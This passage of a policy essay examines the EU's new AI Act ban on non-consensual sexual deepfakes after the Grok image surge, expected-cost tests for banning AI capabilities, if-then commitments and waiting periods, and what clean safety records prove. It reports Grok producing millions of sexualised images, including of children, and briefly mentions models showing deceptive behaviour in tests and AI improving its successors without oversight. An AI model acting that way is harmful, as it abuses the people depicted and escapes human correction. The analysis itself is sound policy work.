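| Possibly relevant to the high-risk list (Annex III) | 10% | Examined |

That left about 1,100 incidents to examine, of which some 760 concerned Article 5. The Commission acknowledged that the database was incomplete and unverified, that many incidents happened outside Europe, and that the summaries were often too short to classify properly. A database built from news reports also over-represents harms that journalists can see, such as a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl. It may miss the case of a traveller whom border guards question for longer because software labelled her nervous,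 since she may never find out why they did.

The review is inconsistent about what counts as hypothetical. It defines hypothetical incidents as those that had not caused any harm when someone reported them, but a later passage keeps incidents in which damage had occurred or was reasonably likely to occur. The definition would exclude a near miss, such as a dangerous system that the developer withdrew before it caused harm, while the later passage might keep it. Under either rule, a danger that researchers had shown only in a laboratory would probably have dropped out at this stage.

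The Commission looked closely at two groups of the remaining incidents. The first involved AI systems made for scams. The Commission thought Article 5's ban on manipulation might already cover these, but only if the victim's financial harm was significant and there was a plausible causal link between the loss and the AI, so it wanted to see how member states interpreted "significant". The second involved AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, including images of children. The bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover these systems, because they don't manipulate their victims into doing anything. The Commission called this a "potential" gap, and the review found no others.

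### Warnings before Grok

Sexual deepfakes were an old problem by then. An app called DeepNude, which turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, appeared in 2019. In September 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used an app to make fake nude pictures of them. At its peak that year, the forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, according to researchers cited in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

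EU negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023 without banning tools that make fake nude pictures. They required labels on deepfakes, which does little for the person shown in one of these pictures. A separate directive of May 2024 requires member states to make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive is aimed mainly at the people who publish the images, and member states have until June 2027 to comply.

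By July 2025 the Commission had the relevant incident reports, and several respondents to its consultation had raised the subject. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus without a ban on these systems.

### The Grok episode

Six weeks later, on 31 December, Elon Musk posted a picture that Grok, his company's chatbot, had generated of him in a bikini. Users of his social network X could ask Grok to alter other people's photographs, and it published the results. Many asked it to undress women and children. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine.

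Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. They took 525,000 images from the first week of January, used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 65% as sexualised images of men, women or children, which suggests a total of just over 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. Random sampling error alone means that total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

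A third group, AI Forensics, found a similar pattern in its own sample of more than 20,000 images, 53% of which showed people in minimal clothing (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026).

These figures measure sexualised images, a wider category than illegal ones. CCDH counted pictures of people in swimwear and did not look at the prompts or establish consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some users were altering pictures of themselves, as Musk had. But public complaints from women who had not agreed show clearly that many images were abusive, and the scale was far beyond that of Mr. Deepfakes.

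X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and later stopped Grok's public account from putting real people in bikinis, but the Grok app and website still let users make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

### How the ban became law

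Members of the European Parliament called for a ban in mid-January, and the Commission replied that it was "looking into the matter", according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). The Commission can't amend Article 5 by itself, so adding a prohibition required a bill. One bill, the Omnibus, was already before Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate.

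One government warned in its comments on the bill that a ban might duplicate existing EU law. The most likely overlap was with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened an investigation into X in January. But that law covers online platforms and search engines, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out, so it could apply to Grok on X but not to a separate undressing app. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that there was perceived to be a "lacuna in the law".

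Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* that the Council added the ban at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole bill. The Council's version also covered child sexual abuse material. Parliament backed its own version by 569 votes to 45, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Both versions exempted systems with adequate safeguards.

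| Date | Step | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus without a ban | – |
| 31 December 2025 | Surge of Grok images begins | 1.4 |
| 13 March 2026 | Council adds a ban to its position | 2.4 |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adds a ban to its position | 0.4 |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators agree on the text | 1.4 |
| 20 May 2026 | Commission publishes its review of the list | 0.4 |
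| 27 July 2026 | Omnibus enters into force | 2.2 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban starts to apply | 4.2 |

The political agreement came just over four months after the surge began, and the ban applied after eleven months. That is quick for a European law, but a suitable bill happened to be under negotiation already, and governments wanted to pass it before August because it delayed the high-risk duties.

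The review was published 13 days after the political decision. Its incident data ended seven months before the Grok surge, so it did not include the event that persuaded legislators. The Commission's analysis may have had some influence before publication. Bertuzzi reported on 11 March that the Commission had written to a member of Parliament that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. But by then several governments were already demanding an entry on the list.

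The older data show that someone could identify the gap without Grok. If the review had met its deadline of August 2025, it would have come out three months before the Omnibus proposal, and the Commission could have put the ban in the bill from the start. But it is less clear that the ban would have applied before New Year's Eve, because even at the pace lawmakers kept in 2026, a bill proposed in August 2025 would have needed until the following summer. Governments finally acted because of millions of images on a public website, which is about as direct as evidence of harm can be.

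### What the new entries ban

The recitals to the amendment give both kinds of reason. They describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence that violates dignity and private life, and they cite widespread use of the tools and lasting psychological harm. Campaigners had also combined the two. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief from the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, called the images gender-based violence and pointed to their "silencing effect" on women in public life.

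But the bans themselves don't require harm. The first new entry covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A victim doesn't have to show distress, lost work or even that anyone else saw the picture. The entry on child sexual abuse material doesn't require an identifiable victim. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting such material, explains that the entry can cover synthetic pictures that don't originate from a photograph of any child. The recitals justify this partly by the risk that such pictures normalise sexual violence against children.

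The definition of intimate material is narrow enough to leave out much of what Grok produced. It excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if no intimate parts are visible and the person isn't engaged in sexually explicit activity. The ban therefore doesn't cover an ordinary bikini picture, even if the person shown objects to it. None of the published estimates counted images by this definition, so nobody knows how many of the 1.8 million or 3 million it would cover.

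#### Safeguards that keep a system legal

A provider can break the new bans by selling a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden material, as is the case with most undressing apps. It can also break them by selling a general system without adequate safeguards, if the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. Safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

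The recitals suggest that a provider could remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter prompts and outputs, restrict certain uses and look for patterns of abuse. It doesn't have to do all of these. Its measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A provider that runs its model on its own website can follow up reports of misuse. The recitals make allowances for providers that have published their models openly, since they have fewer ways to correct problems.

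"Sufficiently reduce" is open to interpretation. The New York Times estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day during the surge. If all of them had been prohibited, a filter that stopped 99.9% would still have let through 200 a day, which a regulator could call a large reduction or a serious failure. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so providers have to comply before they know the Commission's final interpretation.

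The burden of proof in enforcement is also split. Inadequate safeguards are part of the offence, which suggests that the authority has to prove the safeguards were inadequate. But the word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider should have test results ready, which only the provider can easily produce.

Professional users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately, so the case of the boys of Almendralejo is a matter for criminal law. For child abuse material, the ban allows for police work and for testing whether a system's safeguards are effective.

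Small companies pay at most €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so an undressing app with annual sales of €2 million would face a fine of no more than €140,000. Many undressing sites are also based outside the EU. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women and four men in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight of them, all women, were in manipulated images that were still online. The researchers want the ban to cover gateway sites that direct people to undressing tools, and they want duties placed on the app stores and payment companies that serve them.

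The condition on safeguards could be useful for other entries. A malware ban modelled on the 2026 entries could cover even a general-purpose model, if users could reproducibly get malware from it and its developer had not taken adequate precautions. Regulators could test for the first of these conditions without waiting for an attack.

### A legal test about rights and a filter about harm

Sexual deepfakes met the Commission's legal test, which is about rights, and passed the screening for harm that the Commission used in practice. Emotion recognition at borders might well meet the legal test, but it had no comparable record of incidents and was not added to the list.

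Some of the original entries would also have been hard to justify under this method. No EU government was known to be running a general score of its citizens when legislators banned social scoring, so the Commission might have classed it as a hypothetical risk. Face scraping was already happening, but data protection law applied to it, as Clearview's fines showed, and the Commission could have concluded that there was no gap in the law. Legislators could ban both practices on the ground that they were wrong, and still can, but the Commission uses its method to decide which proposals reach them with official support. Campaigners who want emotion recognition banned at borders would probably do better to document travellers it has wrongly flagged than to commission another legal opinion on dignity.

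## The view that the standard should vary with the stakes and the type of rule

Some people see no reason to demand the same evidence for a ban on emotion recognition at borders as for a ban on a model that can write cyberattacks, because the two bans would prevent very different losses. On this view, a government needs less proof when the possible harm is larger, harder to reverse or easier to prevent. It also needs less for a light or temporary rule than for a permanent ban.

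Courts already vary the standard of proof with the stakes and the type of order. An American jury needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict, but it can usually award damages if it finds the claim more likely true than not. A judge can act on weaker evidence when ordering a factory to stop dumping waste until trial than when ordering it to stop permanently.

### The expected-cost threshold

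Suppose allowing a capability brings a benefit *B* and a probability *p* of a harm *H*. The expected harm is *p* × *H*. If a ban would prevent all of the harm and lose all of the benefit, it is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, or when *p* is greater than *B*/*H*.

Suppose the exploit-writing model would give security teams $1 billion in benefits beyond what existing tools provide. If the attack that people fear would cost $20 billion, the threshold is 5%. If it would shut down power and payment systems on several continents and cost $10 trillion, the threshold is 0.01%. Evidence that puts the probability at 1% would not justify a ban in the first case, but in the second the expected harm would be 100 times the benefit.

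Judge Learned Hand made the same comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. He held that an owner's duty to take a precaution depends on whether the precaution costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Hand applied this test after the barge had sunk, but a legislator has to estimate the loss before it happens.

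The threshold level of risk is separate from the standard of proof. A law could require a regulator to show that the risk is more likely than not to exceed one in 10,000. Justice Stevens's benzene test had this two-part form. When the stakes are higher, the regulator has to show only a lower level of risk, but it still needs careful evidence.

Few bans work completely. If a ban prevents only a fraction *e* of the expected harm, the threshold rises to *B*/(*e* × *H*). If criminals can get a similar model from abroad and the ban stops only a quarter of the harm, the 5% threshold rises to 20%, because law-abiding security teams still lose the whole $1 billion. With the same *e*, the 0.01% threshold rises to 0.04%. If the ban handed the lead to a less careful country, *e* could be negative, and then no value of *p* would justify the ban.

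### What a temporary ban can buy

A six-month ban on the same model might cost security teams only $100 million, and researchers could use the time to find out whether the danger is real.

Suppose that *p* is 2% and *H* is $20 billion. Releasing the model now is worth $1 billion minus $400 million of expected harm, or $600 million. A permanent ban is worth nothing, so the simple threshold favours release. But suppose six months of testing would show for certain whether the model will cause the attack. There is a 98% chance that the model passes and security teams get the remaining $900 million of benefit, and a 2% chance that it fails and the ban becomes permanent. Waiting is therefore worth 0.98 × $900 million, or $882 million, which is more than either alternative.

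More generally, let *d* be the benefit lost during the wait and *s* the share of dangerous models that the tests would catch. If no safe model fails the tests, waiting is better than releasing when *p* is greater than *d*/(*s* × (*H* − *B* + *d*)). With perfect tests, that threshold is about 0.5%, a tenth of the threshold for a permanent ban. If the tests catch half of dangerous models, it is about 1%. If they catch none, *s* is zero and waiting has no benefit unless defenders use the time to patch their software.

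Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for a government deciding whether to develop a natural area. A government can put off building a dam and still build it later, but it can't get the valley back once it has flooded it. If officials expect to learn more about the valley's value, they should count the loss of that choice against building now. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often.

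In AI, publishing a model's weights is the closest equivalent to flooding the valley, because the developer can't recall them. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it can't undo any damage done in the meantime. Option value therefore supports a temporary ban on publishing weights more strongly than one on supervised access. It can also count against a ban, because some losses from delay are permanent too, such as the death of a patient whom an earlier drug would have saved. A six-month ban that officials keep renewing eventually causes as much loss as a permanent one.

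### Harms too large for the formula

The formula breaks down when *H* is enormous. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at over $10 million. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion. The threshold for banning something with a $1 billion benefit is then one in 80 million, and for a $1 trillion benefit it is one in 80,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction estimates is strongest for risks this small, because nobody can tell a risk of one in 80 million from a risk of one in a billion. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they call estimating the risk from AGI "not meaningful". Even the wide disagreement between AI experts and specialist forecasters in the 2022 tournament doesn't change the result, because both groups' median estimates are far above the threshold.

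If a tiny chance of extinction were enough to justify a ban, almost any story would justify one, as Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with Pascal's wager suggests. An engineer might use a spreadsheet to design a chip on which someone trains a superintelligence that kills everyone, and few people would confidently put the chance below one in 80 million. Sunstein's objection also applies, because a banned system might have stopped a deadly pandemic. The decision would then depend on which of two unmeasurable probabilities is larger.

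The usual fix is to require a minimum level of scientific plausibility. A hazard counts only if scientists can describe a credible mechanism and have some support for each step. The EU court's rule against "mere conjecture" in *Pfizer* could set this minimum. The exploit-writing model would meet it and the spreadsheet wouldn't.

But a hazard just below the floor counts for nothing, while the probability of one just above it gets multiplied by $80 quadrillion, which outweighs almost any benefit. For extinction, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether the hazard clears the floor, and the graded view becomes the plausible-hazard view. A danger that nobody has studied can't clear the floor, however serious it is. A legislator could demand better evidence for each step as the ban gets more expensive, which seems sensible, but that would be a judgment and not a result of the formula.

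A lot then depends on what counts as support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts comparisons with historical cases, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It argues, for example, that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The Manhattan Project's history partly supports this. Its physicists were confident enough in the uranium bomb to send it to Hiroshima without a full test, but they tested the plutonium design first. They had a theory backed by measurements of nuclear reactions, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what an AI model will do.

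The California report recommends independent checks on what companies say about risk, partly because oil companies had documented the dangers of climate change internally and misrepresented critical data. It also endorses measuring marginal risk. A regulator who accepted both points would still have to decide whether evidence from a simulation is enough to justify a ban or only a reporting requirement.

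### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but not to delay a reporting requirement, because reports supply the missing evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule.

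They list 15 goals for process rules, including registering advanced models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. None of these goals requires agreement about which AI risks are real. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the goals, and the United States had fully met one by setting up a government institute for AI safety.

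The expected-cost formula shows why information matters so much to their argument. A registry of models is cheap but stops few attacks by itself. If it cost $2 million and prevented a thousandth of the $20 billion harm, its threshold would be 10%, twice as high as for an effective ban. Its main benefit is that officials can use it to choose which models to test, and so make better decisions later. They can do this only if the agency has staff to read the filings.

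Developers may object that the paperwork is a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised some of the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. Another objection is that the reports could lead to bans or lawsuits. They answer that officials would then be acting on evidence, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information about what it consumes. This is a good answer about bans but a weaker one about lawsuits, which already discourage companies from putting dangers in writing. Casper and colleagues suggest letting courts compare a company's documentation with that of its competitors, so that sparse documentation would count against it. None of the seven governments they examined did this.

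A process rule can also work as a ban. A duty to commission an outside assessment is a process rule if the developer may release the model whatever the assessor finds. But if release depends on a favourable assessment that no current method could produce, the duty prevents release, and legislators should ask for the same evidence that a ban requires.

### Triggers agreed in advance

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment specifies in advance a capability, which he calls a tripwire, and the protections a developer must have once a model reaches it. If the protections aren't ready, the developer has to delay. Several AI companies have adopted their own versions.

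Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if it would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. From then on, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must secure the weights well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

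Nobody can run the decisive experiment, because volunteers would have to make and release a real weapon. Researchers can instead give volunteers similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, or test the model on easier questions about biology. A model that fails the easier questions is unlikely to manage the hard task, but passing them doesn't show that it can. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the protections apply when tests show a model getting close to the tripwire. This allows more time but means acting on weaker evidence.

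An if-then rule splits *p* into two parts, the chance that a capability arrives and the chance that it then causes the harm. Suppose there is a 5% chance that next year's models will have some capability, and a 20% chance of a $20 billion harm if they do. Then *p* is 1%, below the 5% threshold for a permanent ban. Once tests confirm the capability, *p* rises to 20% and a ban is justified. A legislature could pass that ban now, to take effect only if tests confirm the capability. Its members would have to agree on the 20%, but they could disagree about whether or when the capability will arrive and still vote for the same text.

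The approach suits sudden disasters that someone can prevent. Karnofsky thinks it is less suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, which governments may have to notice and correct as they go. He also doubts that voluntary promises will stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He expects the approach to need regulation and probably international coordination.

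### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that includes both a power to impose bans and a lighter rule that applies automatically. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow development enough to make it safe.

The ban power would let the government block the release of a frontier model, or its training and internal use, if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. "Unacceptable" is a looser test than the one in Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which required a foreseeable and imminent danger of a specified size. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s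 “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power but doubts any procedure can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

The lighter rule is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The rule is meant to prevent AI from building its own successors without human intervention or understanding. It would require showing that the new model was much more capable, but not that it was dangerous. On the graded view, this low bar is reasonable because the wait is short and the company could still use the model for other purposes.

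How long a delay the wait would produce is less clear. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the research group where Lifland works. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only 126 days because researchers keep using the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The two results aren't independent, since both come from the same group's modelling, and Lifland stresses the wide uncertainty. In September, Amodei had written about what pacing could achieve if it gained "even an extra year or two".

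Anthropic itself has promised to wait only 14 days, as an experiment, though its CEO, Dario Amodei, has said that the period may grow. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that the company was in effect offering to slow down to 85. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

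A wait has option value only if someone uses it to learn something. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of a model with an auditor and, for a fixed number of days, use that version internally only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear when many copies of a model work together or when a task runs for a long time. The time useful tests take is a better basis for setting the length of the wait than the size of the slowdown.

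### Moving triggers and convenient numbers

Companies can easily accept a trigger while it is far off, but critics expect them to renegotiate it once complying becomes burdensome. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since met or nearly met those conditions, and development has continued. The commitments were hypothetical, so no company broke one. They were also vague, and a single deceptive answer in a test is a poor reason to stop a whole industry. But the exercise suggests that people get used to a warning sign as it approaches.

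Karnofsky suggested that voluntary commitments could also include an "escape clause" letting a company stop complying if a noncompliant rival is close to building a more capable model. In a close race, most companies could find such a rival. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended to competition and pressure from investors.

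A law removes much of the need for an escape clause because it binds all domestic rivals equally, though it may not bind foreign ones. Legislators can also weaken a trigger, but they could make that harder for themselves by requiring the agency to publish its evidence for any change and to apply the change only to models that start training afterwards. Regulators could then correct a badly chosen trigger, as one based on GPT-2's abilities would have been, without exempting a model that had just failed its tests.

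The other common complaint is that officials can choose *p* and *H* to get the answer they want. Suppose reasonable estimates for the exploit-writing model range from 1% to 10% for the probability and from $5 billion to $50 billion for the harm. The expected harm then ranges from $50 million to $5 billion, so if the benefit is $1 billion, an official could defend either decision.

Officials would have less room to do this if they had to publish *B* and *H* before the tests and use the same values for similar capabilities. They could also calculate the threshold first and then ask whether the evidence puts the risk above it. If everyone accepts $20 billion as the harm but estimates of *p* still run from 1% to 10%, the 5% threshold for a permanent ban falls within that range, so the formula can't settle the dispute. The threshold for a six-month ban with reliable tests, about 0.5%, is below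 every estimate, so both sides would have reason to accept the temporary ban while they argue about the permanent one.

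## Whether proof of harm can work when the first occurrence is a catastrophe

A law that bans an AI capability only after *k* harmful events allows at least *k* of them, and usually more, because legislators need time to act after the *k*th. Even the European Union's quick ban on sexual deepfakes took eleven months to apply.

For many harms, waiting for proof is tolerable. A regulator can wait until hiring software has wrongly rejected 50 people, make sure they are compensated, and then ban the software. But if a single event could kill a million people or do irreversible damage, even *k* = 1 is too many. A rule based on past harm can prevent only a repeat of such a first-occurrence catastrophe.

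Most people who want evidence before a ban, including Newsom, accept this. But they still have to decide how much the absence of past catastrophes should reassure them, and what evidence can replace observed harm.

### What a clean record shows

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. The same rule applies to drug trials. If companies have deployed an AI capability 500 times without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the probability of one is about 0.6% per deployment.

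A clean record over 500 deployments is compatible with a 0.6% risk of catastrophe in each one. At that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 500 is 1 − 0.994^500, or about 95%. Lowering the upper limit on the risk to one in a million per deployment would take about three million safe deployments, or more than 8,000 years at one a day.

The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit rather than a best guess, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that it becomes too pessimistic when someone combines several of these limits. A best guess depends on the starting assumption. A statistician who starts by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely would put the chance of a catastrophe in the next 500 deployments at about 50%. One who starts with the Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, would put it at about 29%. *The Role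 of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and recommends using everything already known about the event, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is good advice for surgeons, who know a lot about similar operations, but people disagree about what is already known about a new AI capability.

A clean record can still refute an alarming claim. If each deployment had carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, the odds against 500 safe ones would have been more than 100 billion to one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the limits of this kind of evidence. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to produce some harmful output at a given rate or at half that rate, and then runs 520 prompts without seeing it.

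| Higher rate | Lower rate | Probability of the higher rate after 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 49.99% |

In the last row, the tester has learned almost nothing. A single harmful output would have raised the probability of the higher rate to about 67%. That is an acceptable way to learn in a laboratory, but if the harmful output is a real catastrophe, the tester can get informative evidence only from the outcome everybody wanted to avoid.

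### Why past deployments carry over badly

These calculations assume that every trial involves the same system under the same conditions, and that the trials are independent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for bounding failures nobody has seen yet, and it explicitly assumes independent inputs and a fixed pattern of use. Deployed AI does not satisfy any of these assumptions well.

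Developers replace their models every few months. If only the last 100 of the 500 safe deployments used the current model, the upper limit for that model is 3%, five times the limit from all 500. The other 400 may be worse than irrelevant if they make people complacent, since an older model that couldn't write exploits was bound to have a clean record on them.

Deployments of the same model aren't independent. They share one set of weights, so a trick that gets past the safeguards in one will probably work in the others. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines the same problem in tests of the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It finds that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software may pass a long series of similar tests while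 having an unacceptably high failure rate. If 500 similar deployments without a catastrophe are worth only 20 independent ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of catastrophe per deployment rises from 0.6% to 14%.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a failure has been fixed, it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume the fix changed nothing than to start again from zero. Suppose an engineer treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start and wants a 90% probability that a system will get through its next 100 uses. That takes 899 clean trials. If the system fails on the last of them, starting afresh would require another 899, while keeping the record would require another 950. Even the more cautious method may require too few trials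 for AI, because retraining a model to remove one fault can introduce others.

Drug regulators avoid much of this trouble because the drug stays the same and side effects are usually common enough to count. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives the example of liver damage, which doctors can detect with a laboratory test, record, and add up across patients. There is no similar series of cases for catastrophes from advanced AI. A closer comparison is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Casper and colleagues point out that it had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. From nine successful flights alone, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster was below about 28% per flight.

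### Catastrophes that leave no observers

A record can also be clean because a catastrophe would have left nobody to read it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates this with enormous volcanic eruptions. If 100 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of such an eruption in some period, and their inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one, then on average 50 planets have no eruption and five of the other 50 still have inhabitants. Geologists would find a past eruption on 5 of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9%, although the true rate was 50%. Anyone who took this record at face value would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, every inhabited planet would have a clean record, however likely eruptions were. The paper concludes that people should have no confidence in history as a guide to how likely events that nobody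 survives are.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that survivors see too few eruptions but points out that their survival is itself evidence, because life is less likely to last on a dangerous planet. In the kind of model he examines, the two effects cancel out. Suppose a geologist finds no eruption and wonders whether the chance of one was 50% or 5%. A planet avoids an eruption 50% of the time in the first case and 95% of the time in the second, so the finding favours the lower figure by 1.9 to 1. An observer who was never in danger would draw the same conclusion from the same rocks.

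Thomas's argument seems right for this model, but the dispute makes little difference to AI, where the record is short. On Ćirković and colleagues' view, the fact that no technology has ever destroyed humanity is worthless as evidence. On Thomas's view it counts, but even if humanity had survived ten comparable technologies, the upper limit on the risk from the next would be 26%. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* uses humanity's much longer record of surviving natural disasters to put an upper limit on the risk from things like asteroids and volcanoes, but that limit doesn't cover dangers that people create.

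### When the safety argument is wrong

Without a useful record, a developer or scientist may offer a calculation showing that a catastrophe is almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

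P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times higher than the report's. Almost all of that estimate comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

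Ord and colleagues cite a model which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, so assuming an error rate of one in 1,000 is fair to scientists. Experts also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

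The main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of the same. Because natural collisions in space have not destroyed the stars, they put the risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far above the risk they reported.

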